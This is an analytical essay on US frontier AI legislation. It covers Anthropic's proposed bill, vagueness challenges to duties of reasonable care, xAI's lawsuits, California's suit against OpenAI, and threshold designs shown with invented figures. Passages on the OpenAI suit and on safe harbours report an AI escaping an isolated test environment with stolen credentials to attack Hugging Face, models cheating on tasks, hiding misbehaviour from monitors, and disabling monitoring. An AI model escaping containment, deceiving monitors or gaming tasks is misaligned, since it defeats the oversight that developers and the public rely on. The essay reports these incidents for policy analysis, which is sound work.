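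Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the bill's test for suspending a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court of all this, and no other agency could suspend a model.

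The figures specify how large the harm must be but not how likely. Suppose officials think a model has a 2% chance of helping someone kill 5,000 people within a year. The possible harm is a hundred times the threshold, but a judge could reasonably doubt that a 2% chance makes it foreseeable, or that a year is soon enough to be imminent. The word "imminent" is a particular problem for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because blocking the release once an attack is imminent would be too late to prevent it.

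Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that some critics said the numbers would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. That overstates their effect, since a limit on one government power doesn't make it lawful to kill 49 people. But the numbers matter more here than in California's law, which uses the same ones. If they are too high, a company under California's law may leave a smaller danger out of its published framework, whereas under Anthropic's bill the government can't use this power to stop the model.

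Safety advocates objected more to the procedure. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge could consider that harm anyway, but a developer's lawyer could argue from the statute that it should get less weight.

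Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Auditors in Gujarat did much the same when plants hired them directly. The Commerce Department could not correct this later, because the draft gave it no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change.

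Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had promoted since June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Hashim thought the company was mainly protecting itself from an executive branch that had treated it capriciously. He also thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

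The worry about arbitrary officials is legitimate, but requiring a court hearing before any order would delay the response to a danger that is supposed to be imminent. Congress could let the department halt a model for two weeks and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The developer would lose at most two weeks to a bad decision, and the public would have some protection while the court considered the evidence.

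After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the clause overriding state law was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. As written, the clause would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it already was. A narrower clause could fix that problem. Cimino suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections, but he did not promise to change the test the Commerce Department would have to meet in court.

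## Are duties of reasonable care too vague?

Lawyers who call a duty of reasonable care too vague may mean that it is unconstitutional, because US courts can strike down a law if people can't tell what it forbids or if it lets officials enforce it however they like. A company's managers usually mean that they can't plan around it. They don't know how much testing will satisfy a court, so they may do far more than the public needs or avoid doing business in the state altogether. A duty could easily survive a constitutional challenge and still be very hard to plan around.

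### What makes a law unconstitutionally vague

The Supreme Court has developed its test over more than a century, mostly by deciding whether particular phrases were clear enough.

| Case | Words in dispute | Did the vagueness objection succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| *Nash v. United States* (1913) | A ban on restraint of trade, which courts had read as "undue" restraint | No |
| *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) | The "current rate" of wages in the "locality" | Yes |
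| *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) | Noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school | No |
| *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) | Items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs | No |
| *Johnson v. United States* (2015) | "Serious potential risk of physical injury" | Yes |
| *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) | "Substantial risk" of physical force | Yes |

In *Nash*, turpentine executives argued that nobody could know in advance which restraints of trade a jury would consider undue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that a person's fate often depends on whether they judge a matter of degree the way a jury later does. Someone who causes a death, for example, may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or nothing, depending on how dangerous the act was.

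In *Connally*, the Supreme Court held that an Oklahoma law was too vague because people of common intelligence could only guess at what it required. The law required contractors on public works to pay at least the current local wage, or face a fine or prison. But employers in the same area paid different wages for the same job, and it was unclear how far a locality extended. The Court distinguished this law from those that use phrases with a well-settled meaning in the common law, and "reasonable care" is such a phrase.

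The Court gave three reasons for the vagueness doctrine in *Grayned*. A vague law can trap innocent people, leave police officers and juries to make policy case by case, and deter people from lawful speech. But the Court also accepted that language can't be mathematically precise. It upheld a ban on noise near schools because people could judge a noise by its effect on lessons.

In *Hoffman Estates*, a shop that sold smoking accessories challenged its town's new licence requirement for selling drug equipment. The Court found the phrase "designed or marketed" clear enough, which US export controls also use for data-centre chips. The Court said it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation because businesses can look up the law in advance and ask officials what it means. It also tolerates more when the penalties are civil or the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing, and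 less when the law threatens free speech.

*Johnson* and *Dimaya* look more threatening to AI bills that ban "unreasonable risk", because both struck down laws about risk. The law in *Johnson* lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for risky crimes. Judges had to ignore what the defendant had actually done, imagine the ordinary way of committing the crime, and decide how risky that was. The Court abandoned this exercise, but said it did not doubt the validity of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. *Dimaya* extended the decision to deportation, a civil matter, because the consequences are so severe.

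### Would a duty on AI developers survive?

A court that applies a duty of reasonable care looks at a developer's actual conduct, such as which tests it ran and how it responded to the results. Judges and juries have made this kind of decision in accident cases since the nineteenth century. The duty would fall on businesses that can afford lawyers, and most proposals would enforce it with civil fines.

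The closest precedent concerns computer security. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Wyndham under a general ban on "unfair" business practices. Wyndham objected that the agency had never told companies what security it required. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the suit go ahead. It held that the statute gave fair notice because it in effect required companies to weigh the likely harm to customers against the cost of better security. The court added that, after the second break-in, Wyndham should have realized its security might be found inadequate.

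Wyndham could at least have copied other companies, since firewalls and strong passwords were standard by 2008. Frontier developers have fewer standard practices to copy, because their published safety frameworks cover different dangers and a company may rewrite its own several times a year.

No AI model is known to have caused the mass casualties that the bills describe, so a court couldn't compare a developer's precautions with ones that had failed before. This is a bigger problem for a ban on releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" than for a duty to take care, because the duty lets a judge concentrate on what the developer knew and did. The ban would require the judge to estimate the chance of a kind of disaster that had never happened, which is uncomfortably similar to having to imagine the ordinary version of a crime. SB 1047 contained both provisions, and the ban would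 have been harder to defend.

Heavy penalties, such as SB 1047's fines, would weaken the defence further. In *Dimaya*, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that courts shouldn't tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, because many civil penalties are now harsher than criminal penalties. A developer facing a nine-figure fine would certainly cite that part of his opinion, although no other justice joined it.

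Developers can also ask courts to apply the stricter test they use when a law affects speech. That argument is fairly strong against a duty that governs what a chatbot tells people, but much weaker against a duty to stop a model from breaking into other companies' computers.

### What courts have decided about AI statutes

The company xAI has challenged two state AI laws as vague. It first challenged California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers at least 12 topics. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that the law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", that its list of topics is open-ended, and that the company couldn't know whether its summaries "must be 100 words or 100 pages".

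In March 2026 Jesus Bernal, a federal district judge in California, refused to block the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, he observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint, apparently with ease. He also relied on earlier rulings that an incomplete list can give fair warning. Some questions might need an answer later, such as whether the law covers systems a developer licenses from someone else, but xAI hadn't alleged that it licensed any. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

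The ruling was preliminary, and Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech grounds. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief in May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). AB 2013 is a disclosure law, so even a final ruling on its wording would reveal only a little about duties of care. But Bernal's insistence on specific facts would be a problem for any developer that challenged a duty of care before anyone had enforced it.

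Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, for example when an employer uses AI to screen job applicants. In its complaint of 9 April, xAI (2026) objected that the law did not define "reasonable care" or "reasonably foreseeable". It also argued that the attorney general could target political opponents, because he could both write the rules and choose whom to prosecute.

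The complaint devotes only one short paragraph to the duty of care itself. It discusses other phrases, such as "historical discrimination", in much more detail. xAI asked how far back that phrase reaches and whether it includes discrimination against Irish immigrants in the nineteenth century. It also asked whether one consumer's complaint would count as a "credible report" that the company had to pass on to the attorney general. These phrases are more open to a vagueness challenge because courts have far less experience applying them than applying "reasonable care".

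The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists no ruling on vagueness up to 16 November 2026, and no motion for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continued. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, but its argument relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, not on vagueness. On 27 April the court approved an agreement to pause enforcement, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, thought this might make some or all of xAI's claims moot (EPIC).

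DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law requires companies to notify consumers about automated decisions, but it still leaves a lot to judgment. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by Davis Wright Tremaine, which represents xAI in the California case, describes duties that apply when a system "materially influences" a decision. Consumers can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado removed a broad duty that courts know well, and courts will have to interpret several narrower phrases in the new law from scratch.

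### Can a company plan around the duty?

The practical objection holds however these cases end, because a developer has to predict before release what a judge or jury will consider reasonable years later, perhaps after a disaster that makes a remote danger look obvious.

Suppose ten of a company's experts review a new model. Seven think it is ready, and three write memos asking for another two months of tests. If the company releases the model, a court will hear about the disagreement only if something goes wrong. If someone uses the model in an attack, the three memos will be the state's best evidence. The company can protect itself by delaying every release that anyone objects to, which would hold back many harmless models. It can also discourage its staff from writing objections down, which would make dangerous models harder to catch. A requirement to run a particular test for two months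 would give the company much less reason to do either.

A vague duty of care would burden small developers most. A large company can pay for legal advice on every release and spread the cost over millions of customers, while a start-up may have to choose between hiring a lawyer and hiring another engineer.

There is little evidence that companies overcomply or leave. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry feared Colorado's original law would make companies avoid the state, but the legislature replaced the law before it took effect, so the fear was never tested. The threat was fairly credible in Colorado because the four large developers named in xAI's complaint all have their headquarters in California. Leaving California would cost them much more, and a federal duty would be even harder to avoid.

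In California, xAI argued that unclear wording pushes developers to disclose more than the law requires. Yet a day after suing, it published a limited summary that it said revealed no trade secrets, and it argued in court that the law probably required more. xAI responded to the uncertainty by disclosing less, which is also possible in the economic model of uncertain standards.

### Does negligence law already answer the objection?

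Defenders of a statutory duty reply that developers already have to take reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, and they still release models. States have begun to rely on that law. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the risks of ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that the claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, none of which requires a special AI statute.

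Florida's claims may still fail, because a court could decide that a developer owes no duty to a stranger whom a user injures, or that the user's crime is the real cause of the injury. A statute can also let the attorney general act before anyone is hurt. A statutory duty would therefore add to a developer's legal risk, even though the question about its precautions would be familiar. The reply works better as a warning to companies that removing "reasonable care" from a bill won't give them certainty.

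Defenders also point out that courts decide what is reasonable by hearing from experts and looking at what other companies in the industry do. The state laws that require developers to publish their safety frameworks will make it easier to tell what is reasonable, because a company can compare its own plans with its rivals' and try to match the strictest.

But following industry custom isn't always enough to show reasonable care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey after their crews missed the weather warnings because the tugs had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. This protects the public from careless industries but removes some of the certainty that custom is supposed to provide.

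Custom can also become less strict. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, other developers gained an argument that a reasonable company needn't promise to pause. Expert evidence can also conflict. OpenAI's and Irregular's reports on GPT-6 Astra suggest that competent testers can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and a judge would then have to choose between experts on a question the industry hadn't settled.

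### Can a safe harbour make the duty clear?

A legislature can keep the broad duty and add a safe harbour, a set of steps that counts as compliance. A company that wants certainty can follow those steps, and one with a better approach can try to persuade a court that its precautions were reasonable.

Colorado's original law had a weaker version of this. It presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if the developer met the law's documentation and disclosure requirements and any rules from the attorney general, but the attorney general could rebut the presumption. The law also gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation themselves while following a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These provisions make xAI's complaint that "reasonable care" was undefined less persuasive.

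A recognised framework doesn't help much if it is also vague. The institute's framework describes how to manage risk but sets no maximum, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different levels of risk. A technical standard would have to specify things a company can check, such as how long to test a model for cyberattack skills and which results require stronger security.

The more specific the steps, the more easily they become a checklist. Suppose a regulator had published a safe harbour for testing dangerous models in June 2026, whose steps included using an isolated computing environment. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. The AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer could have honestly ticked the box for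 isolation until the escape. A complete safe harbour would have protected that developer from liability, even if its engineers had warned that the isolation was weak.

A rebuttable presumption handles this case better, because the state could still win by proving that the company knew about the weakness. But every such exception restores some of the uncertainty that the safe harbour was meant to remove. A reasonable compromise would give full protection for steps that experts understand well, such as encrypting stored model weights, and only a presumption for tests and containment. The protection should also expire after a year or so unless the regulator renews it, because otherwise companies that have paid to comply will have a reason to defend an outdated list.

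A law can reduce the consequences of honest mistakes without listing the steps a company must take. Colorado's new law lets the attorney general clarify its terms by regulation. Until 2030, it also generally gives a company 60 days to fix a violation before the state sues, if a fix is possible. This grace period works well for a missing notice but would be of little use after a model had copied itself to outside servers, so a frontier AI law should limit any such period to violations that a company can undo.

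### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleged public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). California had dropped the general duty of care from its frontier AI bill a year earlier, and Bonta relied on two older, broader laws instead.

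California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). "Adequately" raises much the same question as "reasonable care" would. The state also alleges deception, with Attorney General Bonta claiming that OpenAI promised safety while its models cheated on tasks, hid their misbehaviour from monitors and attacked other companies (Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). The suit asks the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the risky ones and impose civil penalties.

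OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company would keep working with the attorney general's office on industry-wide safety standards.

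The court hasn't decided any of these claims. In a negligence case, OpenAI's point about other labs would be an argument from custom. That argument would help the company if its precautions were as good as its competitors', but under *T.J. Hooper* it would not be a complete defense.

Much may depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), while OpenAI called it "unprecedented" when it disclosed the attack in July. Bonta described it as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If many of those incidents happened before July, they would support his case, much as the earlier break-ins hurt Wyndham. Later incidents can't prove what OpenAI should have known at the time, and neither can the company's October report that its agents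 could disable monitoring, although that report may help the state argue that a court order is still necessary.

The deception claim is the more definite of the two because a court can compare OpenAI's statements with its records. Public nuisance is much harder to predict. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to remove lead paint they had promoted decades earlier. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply public nuisance law to a manufacturer of opioid painkillers. A developer planning ahead would probably learn more from a statute that required reasonable care in testing and securing AI models.

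The older laws may also cost a company more. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and a judge has some freedom in counting violations. If a judge counted a misleading statement as one violation for each of 400,000 customers, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The judge could choose a much smaller penalty, but OpenAI can't reliably estimate it in advance.

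If California wins, the judge will have to specify what "adequate" safeguards are. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a "reasonably designed" data-security programme, because the order didn't specify what the company had to do. That decision doesn't bind a California court, but OpenAI could raise the same objection to an order that required only adequate safeguards. A more specific order might require OpenAI to disconnect test systems from the internet or have outsiders check each month that they are still isolated. The order would bind only OpenAI, but other developers could copy those steps. If the two sides settle instead, competitors may learn what OpenAI agreed to do without learning whether the law required it.

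## Which combinations of number and judgment make which errors?

A law can combine a numeric threshold with a judgment, or with another number, in several ways. It will cover more harmless models if the added test can bring in models that don't meet the threshold, and miss more dangerous ones if the test can exempt models that do.

| Design | Which models the law covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number or capability | Those that pass the number, plus any that are just as capable | California's SB 1047 in May 2024 |
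| Number and a second condition | Those that pass the number and also meet the other condition | SB 1047's final version |
| Number, then assessment | Those that pass the number and that an assessor then finds dangerous | Heim's proposal to use compute as a filter |
| Number with rebuttal | Those that pass the number, unless the company proves that its model doesn't belong | EU AI Act, above 10^25 operations |
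| Number with designation | Those that pass the number, plus any that a regulator adds | EU AI Act, below 10^25 operations |

"Number or capability" and designation both widen coverage, but the first requires a developer to judge whether its model is as capable as those above the number, while designation leaves that to a regulator. The other three designs narrow coverage. Rebuttal usually takes less official time than assessing every model above the number, because officials only examine models whose companies object.

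### How SB 1047 went from "or" to "and"

SB 1047 at first covered models that used more than 10^26 operations *or* had equivalent capability. By a committee hearing on 18 June 2024, it required more than 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million. Senator Wiener said he did not aim to cover start-ups or people making smaller models, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

The two versions would have covered nearly the same models at first but very different ones later. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million at the start, the price of compute halves every two years, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After four years, $100 million buys 4 × 10^26 operations, so the "and" version covers only models above that figure. The "or" version covers any model that matches what a 10^26-operation model could do at the start, which by then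 takes 6.25 × 10^24 operations, or 1/64 of the "and" version's cut-off.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator thezvi therefore said the change would make the law weaken over time instead of strengthen. He expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million that year. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, published in September 2024, still put the price above $100 million.

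The exemption in the early version would have released many of the harmless models that the "or" had brought under the rules. Without it, a developer could no longer get a harmless model that cost $150 million exempted. The later version would also have missed a dangerous model that cost $90 million.

A company can avoid an "and" rule by missing one of its conditions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger a law's requirements. The paper notes that machine-generated training data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive and takes none. Suppose a developer plans to spend $150 million and use 1.1 × 10^26 operations. It might buy more human-written data, cutting the compute to 9 × 10^25 operations and raising the cost to $170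 million. It would then escape a rule that applied only to projects reaching both 10^26 operations and $100 million, but not a rule that applied to projects reaching either. Nvidia used the same weakness in the first chip export controls.

SB 1047 left less room for this trick, because it calculated cost from the market price of the compute and ignored spending on data. But that made the cost condition a poor measure of danger, because it mostly reflected how cheap compute had become.

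The final bill also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Its definition therefore joined two "and" tests with an "or", and a drafter would have to check each test separately for gaps.

### One hundred invented models

In this invented example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous and 90 are harmless. A compute threshold covers 8 of the dangerous models and 20 of the harmless ones. An assessment finds 90% of the dangerous models it examines and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and is equally accurate above and below the threshold. The fractions in the table are averages.

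| Design | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered | Assessments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Assess every model | 1 | 4.5 | 100 |
| Assess only models above the number | 2.8 | 1 | 28 |
| Cover all models above the number and assess the rest | 0.2 | 23.5 | 72 |

Assessing only the models above the number nearly eliminates over-inclusion, but misses more dangerous models than using the number alone. The assessor never sees the two dangerous models below the number, and overlooks 10% of the eight above it. Covering every model above the number and assessing the rest misses almost no dangerous models, but covers all 20 harmless models above the number and another 3.5 below it.

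These four designs come from two separate choices. A legislature can cover all models above the threshold or assess each one, and it can exempt all models below the threshold or assess those too. Assessing the 28 models above the threshold correctly exempts 19 harmless ones but wrongly exempts 0.8 dangerous ones. Assessing the 72 below it correctly covers 1.8 dangerous ones but wrongly covers 3.5 harmless ones.

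Assessing models below the threshold is much less productive, since officials have to carry out 40 assessments for each dangerous model they find. The EU's small AI Office would need complaints, published test scores or tips from experts to choose which models to assess.

### Who has to prove the case

The example assumes that an assessor has the same error rates whoever carries the burden of proof. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that it is far harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one, so a company that must prove its model safe will often fail even if the model is safe. A regulator that must prove danger will more often miss a dangerous model.

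Suppose the law covers 98% of the dangerous models assessed and 40% of the harmless ones when the company has to prove safety, but 70% and 1% when the regulator has to prove danger.

| Models assessed | Company must prove safety | Regulator must prove danger |
|---|---|---|
| The 28 above the number | Exempts 0.16 dangerous and 12 harmless models | Exempts 2.4 dangerous and 19.8 harmless models |
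| The 72 below the number | Adds 1.96 dangerous and 28 harmless models | Adds 1.4 dangerous and 0.7 harmless models |

Rebuttal can only remove models from the law's coverage, so it lowers the burden on companies but leads to more misses. Designation can only add models, so it reduces misses but increases the burden on companies. The size of each increase depends on the burden of proof. If companies had to prove the safety of every model below the number, the law would cover nearly all the dangerous ones but also 28 more harmless ones, many of them probably from small developers.

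The EU AI Act puts the burden of proof on the company above the threshold and on the Commission below it. With these invented figures, that split misses 0.76 dangerous models and covers 8.7 harmless ones, fewer of each than the threshold alone. But this assumes that the Commission examines all 72 models below the threshold. If it examined only 12, including one of the two dangerous ones, the Act would miss about 1.5. If it never designated any, the Act would miss 2.16, slightly more than the threshold alone, because companies would get a few dangerous models exempted through rebuttal and the Commission would add none. The Commission has not yet announced a designation, so this last case is plausible.

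Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, list other ways to vary an exemption. A company could attest to its own eligibility, a third party could certify it, or a regulator could approve it, and the exemption could be permanent or temporary. One of their examples is a model that hasn't materially contributed to a specific risk after months of use. Such a record would be reasonable evidence about frequent, minor harms but very weak evidence about rare disasters. A model with a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe would have about a 99.5% chance of getting through six months without one.

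### When the number and the assessor miss the same models

The results also change if the assessor's mistakes are related to the number, for example if it still finds nine of the ten dangerous models but the one it misses is always on the same side of the threshold.

| Dangerous model that the assessor overlooks | Missed when assessing only above the number | Missed when covering all above and assessing the rest |
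|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any of the ten | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Always one below the number | 2 | 1 |
| Always one above the number | 3 | 0 |

The assessor's overall accuracy is the same in every row, but the number of dangerous models that the wider design fails to catch rises from zero to one. Judgment below the threshold helps most when the assessor catches the dangerous models that fall there.

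A compute threshold and a capability test may miss the same models. A small model may fall below the threshold because it gets much of its ability from reasoning at length when it answers. A test that allows little time for reasoning would then miss the model for the same reason. Assessors looking for dangerous models below the threshold should therefore allow them ample time and computing power, even though this makes each assessment more expensive.

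### Covering companies instead of models

A law can also set a threshold for companies, as California's SB 53 does in part by using revenue to decide which ones face its heavier duties. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). In the invented example, suppose that companies below the revenue threshold made one of the eight dangerous models above the number and nine of the 20 harmless ones. The heavier duties would then miss three dangerous models instead of two, and cover 11 harmless ones instead of 20.

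In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose making the company the main trigger for regulation. Their sample text covers anyone who spent over $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work aimed at broadly capable models, with reasoning comparable to a typical human's or better, would count. An accountant could add up the spending once someone had judged which projects to include.

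They argue that the companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their models. A trigger based on spending also avoids some questions about compute, such as whether to count a failed training run twice, or how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. It also covers small models from large developers. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

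Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a developer's most important algorithm, an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems, or hundreds of small models might do together what none could do alone. A law that covers the company can deal with all of these. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid, in which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law.

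Their best argument against capability triggers is that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. This is a serious problem for a "number or capability" rule when the developer does the testing. It matters less if a regulator runs the tests, and it mostly disappears if the law already covers the company regardless of the test results.

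One objection is that a company could split itself up, for example by dividing $1.6 billion of spending among four subsidiaries at $400 million each. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions a similar worry about SB 53's revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. This reply is convincing for formal subsidiaries, but less so for loose partnerships between separately owned firms.

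Under-inclusion is harder to fix. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a company-based law will miss the small developers that build them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model, and warn against generic company thresholds such as headcount. Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by headcount, while the law could cover a huge firm in another industry that is merely trying out AI. Counting only spending on frontier AI research would exclude that firm, but it wouldn't bring in a cheap and dangerous model.

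The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz prefers thresholds based on revenue to ones based on compute or training cost. It argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that large and small companies alike try to build successful models, so thresholds tied to development won't separate them. The firm has an interest in the answer because it invests in start-ups. Revenue is probably the better guide to which companies can afford lawyers and auditors, but it is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no product has no revenue, yet it could train one of the largest models in the world. A spending threshold would cover that company from the year it planned the work.

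### What California's experts advised

In their report for Governor Newsom, Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the law's purpose. They distinguish thresholds based on the developer, the cost of building a model, the model's test results, and its impact, such as its number of commercial users. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups could use headcount or revenue. If it wants to prevent misuse, it should look at how well models perform dangerous tasks, and if it fears widespread disruption, it should look at how many people depend on them. SB 53's two conditions make sense on this view, because the legislature wanted both to address catastrophic risk and to spare smaller companies.

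Three practical considerations can override that starting point: when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Timing matters because a developer can't follow rules about its training data if it learns only after release that the law applies. If companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law as a warning of this. California's legislature wrote much the same three considerations into SB 53's yearly review.

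Arnold and Bernardo wanted the report to add four more criteria: how closely the measure tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how easily companies can tell whether the rules apply to them, and how well it holds up over time. No single measure does well on all of them, so they recommend using compute and capability together.

Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They advise against using training compute alone and suggest that it may work best as a first filter because it is easy to apply. They consider tests of dangerous capabilities promising but note that nobody has settled which tests to trust. They also want officials to be able to change both the measure and the figure. SB 53 follows this advice only in part, since its criteria include revenue as well as compute but no assessment of the model.

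### How serious the consequence is

The best design also depends on what happens to a model once the law covers it. Covering a harmless model by mistake wastes some staff time if the law requires only a short report, but if the law blocks the model's release, the mistake could cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars and deprive the public of a useful product.

The next table applies invented costs to the 100 models, using the original error rates and $1 million per assessment. Missing a dangerous model costs less when the requirement is a report, because a report would have prevented less of the harm. Totals are in millions of dollars.

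| Consequence | Cost of each harmless model covered | Cost of each dangerous model missed | Number alone | Assess only above | Cover above, assess the rest | Assess all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short report | 0.1 | 10 | **22** | 56 | 76 | 110 |
| Audit and stronger security | 5 | 200 | 500 | 593 | **230** | 323 |
| Blocked release | 200 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 3,028 | 4,972 | **2,000** |

When a rule requires a report, using a numeric threshold alone costs the least, because assessing models would cost more than the mistakes it would prevent. When a rule requires an audit and stronger security, it is worth covering every model above the threshold and also looking for dangerous models below it. Before blocking releases, the regulator should assess every model. If it can't afford that, the next best choice is to assess only the models above the threshold.

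The last row depends on the cost of a miss. If each missed dangerous model cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the cheapest design would be to block everything above the number and assess the rest, at about $6.8 billion versus $11 billion for assessing all 100. It would also block more than 20 harmless models. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can therefore favour opposite designs even if they agree on how accurate the threshold and the tests are.

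A law can use different designs for different duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have required developers to register models trained with less compute and run benchmark tests on them. Developers of models trained with more compute would have needed a safety plan and a permit. Such tiers also help assessors, because registration and benchmark tests give them information about models they might later have to restrict.

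Current American practice doesn't follow this pattern. State laws use a published number to decide who must write reports, while the federal government has been using a far more serious power without any published test. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier model releases "based on unspecified criteria", although the June executive order had described early government access as voluntary. Like the letter that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales, this approach lets officials act quickly. But a developer can't tell in advance whether it may release its model, and nobody outside the government can count the harmless models officials have held back or the dangerous ones they have let through.
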